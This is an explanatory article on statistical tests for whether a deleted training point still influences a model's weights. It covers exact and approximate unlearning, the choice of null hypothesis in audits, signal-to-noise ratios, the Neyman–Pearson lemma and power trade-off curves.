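# Statistical tests for whether a deleted training point still leaves a trace in model weights

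## What it means to delete a data point from a trained model

A machine learning model's behavior depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps until the model performs well on a dataset of examples. If someone later asks an organization to delete one of those examples, erasing the stored record does not change the weights. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the example's influence from the weights as well. Statistical tests are one way to check whether any influence remains.

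UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants, who may withdraw at any time. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email telling researchers that some participants had done so. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the data. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also give people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Erasing only the record may not achieve what the person wanted. As *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out, information about the person may persist in the model's predictions, and researchers have reconstructed training data by attacking image and language models.

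Nobody can simply cut a record out of a trained model's weights, because it is not stored in any one place. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain that each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. An example used in an early step therefore slightly affects every later step.

### Retraining as the standard of comparison

The most direct way to delete a data point from a trained model is to retrain the model from scratch without it. This is very expensive for large models, but it gives a clear standard. After deletion, the model should look as if the point had never been in the dataset.

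That standard needs a careful definition because training is partly random. The weights usually start at random values, and the algorithm then draws small batches of examples in a different random order on each pass. A number called the training seed fixes these choices. Even with the same seed, parallel computations can finish in a different order and change the result slightly. Two training runs on the same data will therefore usually end with different weights.

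A training algorithm A and a full dataset D determine a probability distribution over model weights, written A(D), rather than a single model. An original model is one draw from A(D). A retrained model is one draw from A(D∖{x}), the distribution that results from training without the deleted point x. An unlearned model is an original model that has been modified by a procedure meant to remove the influence of x.

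Comparing the weights of one original model with those of one retrained model shows very little about whether a data point has been deleted. Bourtoule and colleagues note that two models can differ after training on the same data, or match after training on different data. A test therefore has to compare distributions of models.

Ginart and colleagues say an operation deletes x if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained without x. This standard is called exact unlearning. Full retraining meets it, and so do some methods that need less computation. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into shards, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. When a deletion request arrives, only the model whose shard contained the point needs retraining. On a simple task using a dataset of purchases, this handled eight requests 4.63 times faster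 than retraining everything. On ImageNet, a much harder image classification task, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, with a large loss of accuracy.

Exact unlearning does not always change the model. K-means clustering summarizes data by a small number of center points, and Ginart and colleagues' version rounds each center to a grid. Removing one data point usually shifts a center too little to alter its rounded position, so the algorithm checks whether training without that point would have produced different centers and, if not, keeps the current ones. The deletion is exact even though the centers do not change. Unchanged weights therefore do not prove that a model's operator ignored a deletion request.

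Approximate unlearning relaxes the requirement from "the same distribution" to "a similar distribution", usually in exchange for much less computation. A common way to define "similar" comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much any one person's data can affect a result. For every set S of possible models, it requires

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

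and the same inequality with the two models swapped. This is (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more probable under one procedure than under the other. Setting both numbers to zero brings back exact unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, stress that other measures of distance are equally legitimate, as long as retraining remains the baseline. Some approximate methods come with a mathematical proof of their ε and δ. For most, these values are unknown, which is much of the reason for testing them.

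Matching a retrained model is a weaker requirement than the word "forgetting" suggests, because a retrained model may still give the right answer on the deleted point, having learned from similar examples. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate this with a memorization score, which is the probability that a model gives an example's recorded label when training included that example, minus the same probability when training left it out. A picture of a cat mislabeled "chair" scores high, since hardly any model would answer "chair" without having trained on that picture. An ordinary picture of a cat scores close to zero, so deleting it should change very little, and a model that then failed to recognize it would be less like a retrained model.

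Researchers still disagree about terminology. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of specific examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of whole concepts or behaviors. Yoon and colleagues propose almost the reverse, reserving "machine unlearning" for the removal of specific training data. Both papers describe the task of removing specific data in the same way, and distinguish it from making a model refuse to discuss a subject. A model that refuses every question about the deleted data may differ sharply from one that was never trained on them.

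### Influence, removal and conduct

People who ask whether a data point "is really gone" may be asking any of three questions, and each requires a different comparison.

One question is whether the point changed the distribution of weights in the first place. A researcher can answer it without any unlearning procedure, by comparing models trained with the point to models retrained without it. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) frame the influence of training data as how easily a test can tell models trained on the full dataset from models trained without a chosen part of it. If the difference can't be distinguished from ordinary variation between training runs, removing that part has no detectable effect on whatever the researcher measured.

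Another question is whether an unlearning procedure removed the change that the deleted point made to the weights. Testing this means comparing unlearned models with models retrained without the point, and the definitions of exact and approximate unlearning use the same comparison. The comparison concerns the procedure's behavior over many possible seeds more than any single model it produces.

The remaining question is whether the provider, the party that trains and edits the model, actually carried out the deletion. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, consider a user who can only send queries to a company's model. They use "deletion" to mean leaving the user's data out of training, not wiping it from the company's disks, which is hard for an outsider to confirm. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable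 Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that even full access to the weights cannot show whether the point was deleted, since the same weights can arise from training with or without it. On their view, an auditor testing the provider's claim can only check which procedure the provider ran.

These questions can easily have different answers. If a point had almost no influence, a provider could ignore the deletion request, hand over the original model, and still pass any realistic comparison with retrained models. A provider could also do everything the user asked by retraining without the point, but fail a sensitive test because it used a different batch size than the auditor, which changed the distribution of its models.

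### A hypothesis test on one photograph

All three questions require decisions under uncertainty, and hypothesis testing is the standard method for making them. An example with invented numbers shows the parts of a hypothesis test.

Suppose the deleted point is a photograph of a dog. A provider gives an auditor a model and says the photograph no longer influences it. The auditor runs the model on the photograph and records the probability assigned to the label "dog". This probability is the test statistic, which the auditor will use to decide whether to accept the provider's claim. To learn what values to expect, the auditor trains 1,000 models without the photograph and 1,000 with it, each from a different random seed. Models trained without the photograph typically give 0.63 and models trained with it typically give 0.83, but both groups vary widely and they overlap.

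The auditor starts with a null hypothesis and keeps it unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Here, the null hypothesis is that the provider's model comes from the same distribution as the retrained models. The alternative is that the provider has handed over an original model unchanged. The auditor decides in advance to reject the null if the model gives the photograph a probability above 0.90.

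Of the 1,000 retrained models, 50 exceed 0.90 just because of their seeds. The test therefore has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the null for a provider that really retrained, which is a type I error, or false positive. The significance level, α, is the highest risk of this error that the auditor will accept, here 0.05. A type II error, or false negative, is keeping the null when the alternative is true. Of the 1,000 original models, 740 do not exceed 0.90, so a provider that did nothing would escape detection 74% of the time. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true, here 26%.

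Suppose the provider's model gives the photograph a probability of 0.93, and 21 of the 1,000 retrained models give 0.93 or more. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, is therefore 0.021. Since this is below 0.05, the auditor rejects the null.

This does not mean there is a 2.1% probability that the provider deleted the photograph. The American Statistical Association warned against this reading in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which explains that a p-value describes how the data relate to a hypothesis, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. The mistake is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training.

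The probability of deletion also depends on how many providers are honest. Suppose an auditor applies the 0.90 rule to 1,000 providers, of whom 900 retrained their models and 100 did nothing. The auditor will reject about 45 of the honest providers (5% of 900) and about 26 of the others (26% of 100), so about 63% of the rejected providers did delete the photograph. Among the 929 providers that pass, 74 did nothing. That is about 8%, compared with 10% before the test, so passing such a weak test should hardly change the auditor's belief.

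### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Like the auditor in the example, Sommer and colleagues give the provider the benefit of the doubt by taking as the null hypothesis that the data was deleted. In their setup, α is the accepted risk of wrongly flagging a server that deleted the data, and power is the probability of detecting one that did not.

The auditor could also start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the photograph still influences the model. Low probabilities now count against the null. Of the 1,000 original models, 50 give probabilities below 0.48, so the auditor rejects "not deleted" only below that value. The significance level is still 5%, but it now limits how often the auditor assures the user that the photograph's influence is gone when the model hasn't changed. The same invented models give the following results.

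| Null hypothesis | Reject when the probability is | What α = 5% limits | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider deleted the photograph | above 0.90 | false accusations | 26% of providers that did nothing fail |
| The provider did not delete the photograph | below 0.48 | false assurances | 26% of providers that retrained get cleared |

About 69% of the models in each group fall between 0.48 and 0.90, where neither null can be rejected. If a model gives 0.70, the provider's claim would therefore not be rejected under one rule but would be unsupported under the other, only because the rules start from different assumptions.

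Researchers who study language models often make this choice without discussing it. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark that asks models to forget sets of invented facts, introduced a score called forget quality. The score is the p-value of a test whose null hypothesis is that the unlearned and retrained models' results on the forget set (the deleted examples) have the same distribution. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) treats a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of good forgetting, which places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a trace remains. *Nullify* (2026) describes a perfect match as one where the p-value approaches 1. But in a textbook test on independent samples from identical distributions, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.96 would not indicate a closer match than 0.58. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) is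 more careful, noting that forget quality reflects how detectable a difference is, not how large it is, and that its scale depends on the test's power. These benchmarks delete many examples at once. When only one point is deleted, the difference will usually be harder to detect, so a high p-value will be easier to get.

The result also depends on the exact null hypothesis. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) had an image classifier unlearn ten randomly chosen pictures. Their first null was that a model matched the retrained distribution to within ε = 0.1. The test rejected it every time for models that had been retrained without those pictures but with half as many training steps. They then changed the null to say that the model was at least as close to the retrained models as to the original ones. The models retrained with fewer steps now passed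 every time, while fine-tuning and pruning, two approximate methods that need less computation, failed every time. The second null gives more sensible results for the question a user is likely to care about, but it is a weaker claim, because a model can be closer to the retrained models than to the original ones and still carry some influence from the deleted pictures.

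## How far one data point moves the weights compared with random variation in training

Deleting one point usually shifts the distribution of trained weights very little. Whether a test can detect the shift depends largely on the signal-to-noise ratio d, which is the size of the shift divided by the variation between training seeds.

### The shift from one deleted point

Training searches for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ performs on an example z, and its average over n training examples is

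J(θ) = (1/n) · [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)].

Suppose for now that J has a single lowest point, θ*, and that training always reaches it. At θ* the gradient of J, which gives its slope in every direction, is zero. Each of the n examples still pushes the weights in some direction, but the pushes cancel out.

Removing the deleted point x upsets this balance. If g is the gradient of x's loss at θ*, the gradient of the remaining loss there is −g/n instead of zero. Moving the weights by a small amount Δ changes the gradient by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply J curves in each direction. At the new lowest point the two cancel, so HΔ = g/n and

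Δ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹g.

This is the influence approximation, which Bae, Lin and colleagues set out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024). The shift shrinks as the dataset grows. It is larger for a point that the model fits poorly, because g is then larger. It is also larger in directions where J is nearly flat, because a small change to J can move its minimum a long way in those directions.

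The formula can be checked on an ordinary average. If θ is a single number and the loss is half the squared distance from θ to each data value, the loss is lowest at the average of the data, H is 1, and g is the average minus x. For 1,000 values with an average of 50, the formula predicts that deleting a value of 80 will lower the average by 0.03, and the exact decrease is 0.03003.

Neural networks rarely satisfy the assumptions behind the formula. Their loss may have no single lowest point, and training usually stops before reaching one. Bae and colleagues point out that the formula also ignores when x was used in training, which matters because later training can partly overwrite what the model learned earlier. A more faithful method, unrolled differentiation, follows the effect of x through every training step, but it needs much more computation or memory.

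Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the influence formula a firmer basis for neural networks, whose loss can have many minima. They prove that unrolled differentiation converges to H⁻¹g at whichever minimum a run reaches, apart from a component along perfectly flat directions, if the training steps shrink at a suitable rate and some other conditions hold. When they trained models to predict the strength of concrete, the predictions from unrolled differentiation and the influence formula reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. A researcher can therefore add H⁻¹g/n, computed for an original model, to that model's weights and treat the result as an approximate draw from the distribution of retrained models.

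### Defining the signal-to-noise ratio

When training is random, the shift varies by seed, so Δ now means the difference between the average weights of retrained models and those of original models. The noise is the spread of the weights around their average. The covariance matrix Σ measures how much each weight varies across seeds and how the weights vary together.

For a single weight, d is the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation. For many weights, the definition is

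d² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

The inverse of Σ emphasizes directions in which the weights vary little. Suppose deletion shifts each of two independent weights by 0.02, and their standard deviations across seeds are 0.1 and 0.01. The first weight contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to d² and the second contributes 2² = 4, so d is about 2.01. The second weight provides almost all the evidence, even though both moved equally far.

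Equivalently, d is the largest ratio of the shift to the standard deviation along any single direction in weight space.

If the original and retrained weights both follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same Σ, d alone determines how well a test can tell them apart. The next section converts d into power. Panda and colleagues call the same quantity μ. They apply it to a chosen measurement of the model, such as its loss on a test example, and define influence as the gap between the means of two bell curves with standard deviation 1.

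Calculating d for a whole network is rarely practical. For a model with 10,000 weights, the sample covariance matrix is 10,000 by 10,000 and can be inverted only if it is estimated from more than 10,000 trained models. Researchers therefore tend to assume a simple form for the noise or measure a few outputs instead of the weights.

### What counts as random

The value of d also depends on what the person running the test already knows. If an auditor knows the seed and every other setting, and the hardware repeats each calculation exactly, the auditor can reproduce the weights that a given dataset produces. The noise is then zero, and any difference between the original and retrained weights comes from the deleted point. Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, assume instead that an observer knows the training procedure but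 not the seed. Someone who also doesn't know the rest of the training data faces more uncertainty, because different data would have produced different weights.

Of the choices a seed controls, the initial weights often matter more than the batch order. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested whether removing one digit changed the loss on another. The p-values averaged 0.331 when the runs started from different weights, and 0.025 when they started from the same weights and differed only in batch order.

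Even if the original and retrained models share a seed, so that the deleted point is the only difference between them, training can greatly amplify that difference. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, slightly changed one copy, and trained both on identical batches with all other randomness removed. Changing as little as one weight early in training reliably led the copies to different solutions. The effect fell off quickly for later changes, and networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable.

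Removing a data point makes a similarly small change to the first batch that would have contained it. The difference between models trained with and without the point, using the same seed, therefore combines a consistent effect of the point with an amplified effect that may take a different direction for each seed. The average shift Δ contains only the consistent effect.

Batch order also affects a point's estimated influence, so a score from a single run partly reflects when the point appeared in training. Panda and colleagues trained a network twice on a small set of digits, swapping the positions of two images between runs. Three existing methods for estimating influence gave one of these images a high score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

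### Networks with the same behavior and different weights

Raw weights can also differ between training runs because the hidden units end up in a different order, and this difference is no evidence about the deleted point. A hidden unit is an intermediate value that a network calculates on the way to its output. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. A layer with 10 units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and the initial weights influence which one a run ends up with.

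Two networks can therefore behave identically despite having very different raw weights, which inflates Σ. This also makes average weights hard to interpret, because "the third unit" may compute different things in different runs. If every ordering is equally likely, all units in a layer have the same average weights, and Δ loses most of the effect of deletion on any particular unit.

One remedy is to reorder one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible before comparing weights. Kwok and colleagues did this in some of their measurements. They also measured how much the loss rises along a straight line between two networks, which indicates whether both are in the same low-loss region. In some settings this rise correlated strongly with the distance between the weights, but in general it did not.

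### A published average

A much simpler case allows an exact calculation. Suppose a hospital publishes the averages of p measurements, such as height and blood pressure, over n patients, and someone wants to know whether a particular patient x was among them. Calculating an average involves no random seed, so all the noise comes from not knowing who the other patients were.

Let the patients come from a population with mean μ and covariance matrix C. The averages over n patients then have covariance C/n. Including x in place of a randomly chosen patient shifts the expected averages by (x − μ)/n and hardly changes their covariance when n is large. Putting both into the definition of d gives

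d² = [(x − μ)/n]ᵀ (C/n)⁻¹ [(x − μ)/n] = (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) / n.

The quantity (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The distance measures how far x is from the mean in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between measurements. The squared distance averages p for patients drawn from the population, so d² is about p/n for a typical patient. With 1,000 patients and 10 measurements, d is about 0.1. With 5,000 measurements it is about 2.2, because the small shifts in each measurement add up. A patient twice as far from the mean as a typical patient on every measurement has twice the typical d.

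Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, derive this result from the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the published averages with and without x. They show that its logarithm approaches a Gaussian distribution with mean m*/2 if x is included and −m*/2 if not, and variance m* in both cases. Dividing the gap between the means, m*, by the standard deviation, √m*, gives d = √m*.

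They describe m* as the limit of the Mahalanobis distance divided by n, but their formula correctly uses the squared distance, as the calculation above confirms. Their proof assumes that the measurements are independent and that n and p grow together at a fixed ratio. In simulations with 1,000 records of 5,000 yes-or-no values each, the predictions closely matched how often the test detected a record.

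Azize and Basu also show that if the publisher adds random noise equivalent to doubling the variance of every measurement, d² halves, which divides d by about 1.4. Knowledge of the other patients makes x easier to detect. Anyone who knew every other record could calculate the averages with and without x and see which ones the hospital had published.

The p/n rule shouldn't be applied to a neural network by using the number of weights as p, because the weights depend on each other in complicated ways, whereas each of the hospital's averages adds new evidence about x.

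### Large noise can leave a small shift detectable

In the hospital example, p weak signals combined into a strong one. The same can happen with weights, so comparing total distances is misleading.

Suppose a model has 10,000 weights, each varying independently across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, and deleting a point shifts the average weights by a distance of 0.04. A typical model lies at a distance of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 from the average, which is 25 times the length of the shift. But most of that noise points in other directions. Along the direction of the shift, the standard deviation is only 0.01, so the shift is d = 0.04/0.01 = 4 standard deviations.

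Two original models are typically 1.4142 apart, and an original and a retrained model are typically 1.4148 apart. These distances vary by about 0.01 from pair to pair, so an auditor who looked only at distances would miss the extra 0.0006. Measuring each model's position along the direction of the shift would usually let the auditor tell the two kinds of model apart.

The tester also has to know which direction to use. If the noise is equal in all directions, testing along a direction at angle φ to the true shift multiplies the achievable ratio by cos φ. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with the true shift, so the ratio falls from 4 to about 0.04. Azize and Basu derive the same rule for an attacker who knows only an approximate version of the target record. For models, the influence approximation gives an estimate of the right direction.

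Noise can also be largest in the direction of the shift. If the standard deviation along the shift were 0.08 rather than 0.01, and everything else stayed the same, the total length of the noise would barely change, from 1 to 1.003, but d would drop from 4 to 0.5. The length of the noise is therefore a very poor guide to d.

Something like this is plausible in real training, because flat directions of the loss allow both larger shifts and more variation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues study a simplified model, a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of ending at weights θ is proportional to e^(−βJ(θ)). Larger values of β keep the weights closer to the minimum. Near a single minimum, this distribution is roughly Gaussian with Σ = (βH)⁻¹. Combining it with the influence approximation gives

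d² ≈ (β/n²) · gᵀH⁻¹g.

Halving the curvature in a direction doubles that direction's contribution to d². The shift along the direction doubles, so its square quadruples, but the variance of the noise also doubles.

### An early measurement of both quantities

In an early large-scale study, Hyland and Tople compared the effects of one data point and the random seed on a model's weights. They used four datasets: photographs of planes and birds, handwritten 3s and 5s, US census records, and maps of forest cover. On each, they trained thousands of logistic regression models, which are simple classifiers whose loss has a single minimum, and thousands of small neural networks with one hidden layer. They measured the distances between the final weights of models that differed in one training example, in the seed, or in both.

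Hyland and Tople found that changing the random seed almost always moved the weights further than changing one training example. In a few neural networks, one example had as large an effect as a new seed, and they suspect that the example was used near the start of training in those cases. The usual gap between the two effects suggested to them that ordinary training might already hide individual examples without noise added for privacy.

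To quantify this, they treated training as if it added independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, σ, to every weight. A standard formula from differential privacy then gives

ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · (largest shift)/σ,

where they set δ to one divided by the square of the number of training examples. A smaller ε means that one example is harder to detect. For logistic regression, they used both a theoretical limit on the shift and the largest shift they observed. Neural networks had no such theoretical limit. In the table, the ratios are the largest observed shifts divided by σ, calculated from their figures.

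| Dataset | Logistic regression: ratio | ε from observed shift | ε from theoretical limit | Neural network: ratio | ε from observed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes and birds | 0.69 | 4.19 | 23.10 | 10.9 | 65.9 |
| Handwritten 3s and 5s | 0.69 | 4.22 | 18.17 | 10.8 | 66.0 |
| Census records | 0.33 | 2.13 | 9.77 | 13.5 | 87.1 |
| Forest cover | 0.18 | 1.25 | 3.95 | 6.0 | 42.9 |

None of these values of ε is a valid privacy guarantee, because the proof behind the formula covers only ε below 1 and every value in the table is higher. Hyland and Tople acknowledge this and use the larger values to express how the shift compares with the noise. They also tested their Gaussian assumption, but only one weight at a time. Most weights passed, which is necessary but not sufficient for the weights to be jointly Gaussian.

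The neural networks illustrate the difference between the total length of the noise and the noise along the shift. The network for planes and birds had 521 weights, with noise of 0.443 in each, so the total noise had a length of about 10. The largest observed shift was 4.8. Changing the seed therefore moved the weights further than changing the data did, as Hyland and Tople reported. But if the noise were equal and independent in every direction, that shift would be 10.9 times the noise along its direction, and very easy to detect.

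That ratio is probably not the true d of a typical example. It comes from the largest distance between any two models with the same seed and slightly different data, and the average shift Δ can't be longer than the largest individual shift. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that small differences might grow in a different direction for each seed, which could make Δ much shorter. The real noise may also be unequal, which could raise or lower d. The experiments show that seeds usually move weights further than single examples do, but they don't establish how often a test could detect an example.

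Hyland and Tople also tracked how the noise from random variation and the largest shift from one example changed during training. In logistic regression, the noise started large and then fell as models with different initial weights converged on the same minimum. In neural networks, the noise kept growing, but the largest shift grew faster. Under Hyland and Tople's assumptions, training those networks longer would make a deleted point's trace easier to find.

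### Measuring the effect on predictions

Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problems of comparing raw weights by measuring changes in loss. In their largest experiment, they trained a small image classifier on all 60,000 MNIST training images. They chose 100 training images and 10 test images, and for each of the 1,000 pairs asked whether removing the training image changed the average loss on the test image. For each training set, they used 50 model samples, taking the last five saved versions from each of 10 runs.

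The p-values averaged 0.761, which fits the paper's broader conclusion that noise often hides the influence of a single example. A minority of pairs did show a consistent effect.

The average p-value of 0.761 is nevertheless strange, because a well-calibrated test would give p-values averaging 0.5 if no training image had any influence. Something in the procedure must have made the p-values too high, so they can't show how many images had no effect. The 50 samples also weren't independent, because each run produced five of them. That would normally make p-values too low, so it doesn't explain the high average.

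The experiment may also have missed the strongest trace of each image, because it measured loss on separate test images. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) found that a training image usually affects the model's output most for that image itself or a very similar one. Deleting a digit could therefore have no detectable effect on the loss for any of the 10 test images but still detectably change the model's output for the deleted digit.

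Earlier researchers found that influence functions were poor at predicting the outcome of retraining without a single example, and some concluded that the methods didn't work. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that a low correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is expected when the change from removing an example is tiny compared with the noise in training. A method may predict the distribution of retrained models well but fail to predict any particular one, and it takes many training runs to distinguish such a method from one that doesn't work.

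### Changes in spread and shape

Deletion can change a distribution in ways other than shifting its average. Panda and colleagues compare two harmful data points. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the other raises it by 1 percentage point in only one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. Someone who retrains once will probably notice only the first effect, while someone who retrains many times and keeps the best model will gain more from removing the second point.

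Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose measuring a point's influence by how much removing it changes the whole distribution of a model's outputs. They consider changes in the mean and variance, as well as the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one point caused the largest change in the average prediction. Removing its neighbor changed the average only modestly, but it made the predictions vary much more from run to run and produced the largest Wasserstein distance.

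They found similar cases in MNIST. They used influence functions to pick out training images whose removal should reduce the variance of an output while hardly changing its mean. Retraining without those images changed the output's distribution as predicted.

A test based only on d would miss such a trace, because d compares means and assumes equal spread. Suppose deletion doubles the standard deviation of an output from 1 to 2 and leaves its mean unchanged. Then d is zero, even though the retrained models produce extreme values much more often. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, does reflect the change. For two Gaussians with the same spread, it equals d²/2. In this example, it is about 0.32, as large as for a shift in the mean of 0.8 standard deviations.

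Ye and colleagues use KL divergence because it measures how much an observer could learn about whether a point was in the training data better than comparing only the means of the outputs does. In their framework, comparing only the means gives the older notions of influence and memorization. To avoid training thousands of networks, they approximate the distribution of outputs with a Gaussian process, which they can calculate directly. This took 40 minutes on GPUs, compared with 100 hours for retraining. The calculated differences in means also matched the retraining results better than influence functions did.

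Panda and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that a single number, μ, may often be enough. They prove that the combined evidence from a long series of nearly identical training steps approaches the Gaussian case, which μ describes completely. But the result assumes an observer who sees every step. An auditor normally sees only the finished model, which can carry less evidence than the full series and need not be Gaussian. The MNIST images that changed the variance but hardly changed the mean are a practical reason to check the spread of the outputs as well.

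## How the significance level sets the chance of detecting a trace

If original and retrained weights follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the highest power that any test on a single model can reach depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio d and the significance level α. Lowering α makes false accusations rarer but leaves more traces undetected.

### The most powerful test

Suppose an auditor has one model from a provider. Under the null hypothesis, its weights θ come from the distribution of retrained models, with density p₀. Under the alternative, the provider left the model unchanged, so θ comes from the distribution of original models, with density p₁. The auditor could base a test on any feature of the weights.

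The likelihood ratio p₁(θ)/p₀(θ) is how much more probable the weights are under the alternative than under the null. In a 1933 lemma, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no test with a false positive rate of at most α has more power than the one that rejects the null when this ratio exceeds a threshold h, with h set so that the false positive rate is exactly α.

The reason is that adding a possible result to the rejection region raises both the false positive rate, in proportion to p₀, and the power, in proportion to p₁. The auditor therefore gets the most power by adding the results with the highest ratio of p₁ to p₀ first and stopping when the false positive rate reaches α.

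The proof is short. Let φ*(θ) be 1 where the likelihood ratio test rejects and 0 elsewhere, and let φ(θ) describe any rival test in the same way. Where p₁ > h·p₀, φ* is 1, so φ cannot be larger. Where p₁ < h·p₀, φ* is 0, so φ cannot be smaller. The product (φ* − φ)(p₁ − h·p₀) is therefore never negative, and adding it up over all possible weights gives

power of φ* − power of φ ≥ h · (α − false positive rate of φ) ≥ 0.

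For two Gaussians with the same covariance Σ, the likelihood ratio depends on a single number. Let m be the average of the retrained weights and Δ the shift that deletion causes, and define

t = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(m − θ)/d.

The statistic t measures how far the model lies from the retrained average toward the original average, in standard deviations. It averages 0 for retrained models and d for original models, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The likelihood ratio is e^(dt − d²/2), which rises with t, so the best test rejects the null when t is large enough.

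Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 for α = 0.05. Rejecting when t > z gives the right false positive rate. For an original model, t exceeds z with probability

power = Φ(d − z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| d | Power at α = 0.05 | Power at α = 0.01 | Power at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
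| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The test on the dog photograph had 26% power at α = 0.05, which makes it about as informative as a Gaussian test with d = 1. At d = 0.1, the best possible test detects a trace only slightly more often than accusing 5% of providers at random would.

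A stricter α reduces power by a much larger fraction when d is small. Moving α from 0.05 to 0.001 makes false positives 50 times rarer, but it reduces power by less than 20% at d = 4, about 50% at d = 3, and about 93% at d = 1.

In the table, the alternative hypothesis is that the provider did nothing to remove the point. Partial removal is harder to detect. If an unlearning procedure removes half of the shift and leaves the spread unchanged, d halves. For an original d of 3, this lowers power at α = 0.05 from 91% to 44%.

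The number of weights does not appear in the formula. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact for noise that is equally large in every direction. Detecting a trace is then exactly as hard as telling apart two bell curves on a line, however many weights there are. Azize and Basu reach the same power formula for published averages. In the hospital example, the best test at α = 0.05 would detect a typical patient 6% of the time with 10 measurements and 72% with 5,000.

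### The trade-off curve

Each choice of α gives a lowest achievable type II error, which is 1 minus the highest power. Plotting one error against the other gives a trade-off curve. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, built a general theory of privacy on these curves. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the curve is

lowest type II error = Φ(z − d).

If d = 0, the curve is the straight line 1 − α. An auditor can reach any point on that line without looking at the model, by rejecting at random with probability α. As d grows, the curve bends toward the corner where both errors are zero. Trade-off curves are always convex, because an auditor can choose between two tests at random and so reach any point on the straight line between them.

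The two error rates are equal at one point on the Gaussian curve, where each is Φ(−d/2). That is 40% at d = 0.5, 31% at d = 1, 7% at d = 3 and 0.1% at d = 6. Dong and colleagues describe d = 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically non-private. These labels are judgments about acceptable risk, and a user with a sensitive medical record could reasonably want a lower limit on d.

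The same point on the curve gives the most accurate guesses when original and retrained models are equally common. At d = 1, an auditor who uses it is right 69% of the time, but an auditor who can tolerate only one false accusation in a thousand would catch just 2% of the providers that did nothing. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a test performs at a strict α.

The best test on a model's outputs can never beat the best test on its weights, because the weights determine the outputs, so an auditor with the weights can also run any test on outputs. This follows from a general result about trade-off curves. Dong and colleagues prove that processing data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart, at any α. But a test on outputs can easily beat a badly chosen test on weights, and the best test on weights requires the exact likelihood ratio, which nobody knows for a large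 network.

A single number such as d or the KL divergence cannot always replace the full curve. In the earlier example, deletion doubles an output's standard deviation from 1 to 2 and leaves its mean unchanged. Since d = 0, the Gaussian formula would give a power of 5% at α = 0.05. The likelihood ratio test rejects "retrained" when the output is unusually close to the mean, and its power is 10%. If "original" is the null instead, the test rejects when the output is far from the mean, and its power is 33%. A shift in the mean with the same KL divergence, 0.32, would give a power of 20% whichever hypothesis was the null.

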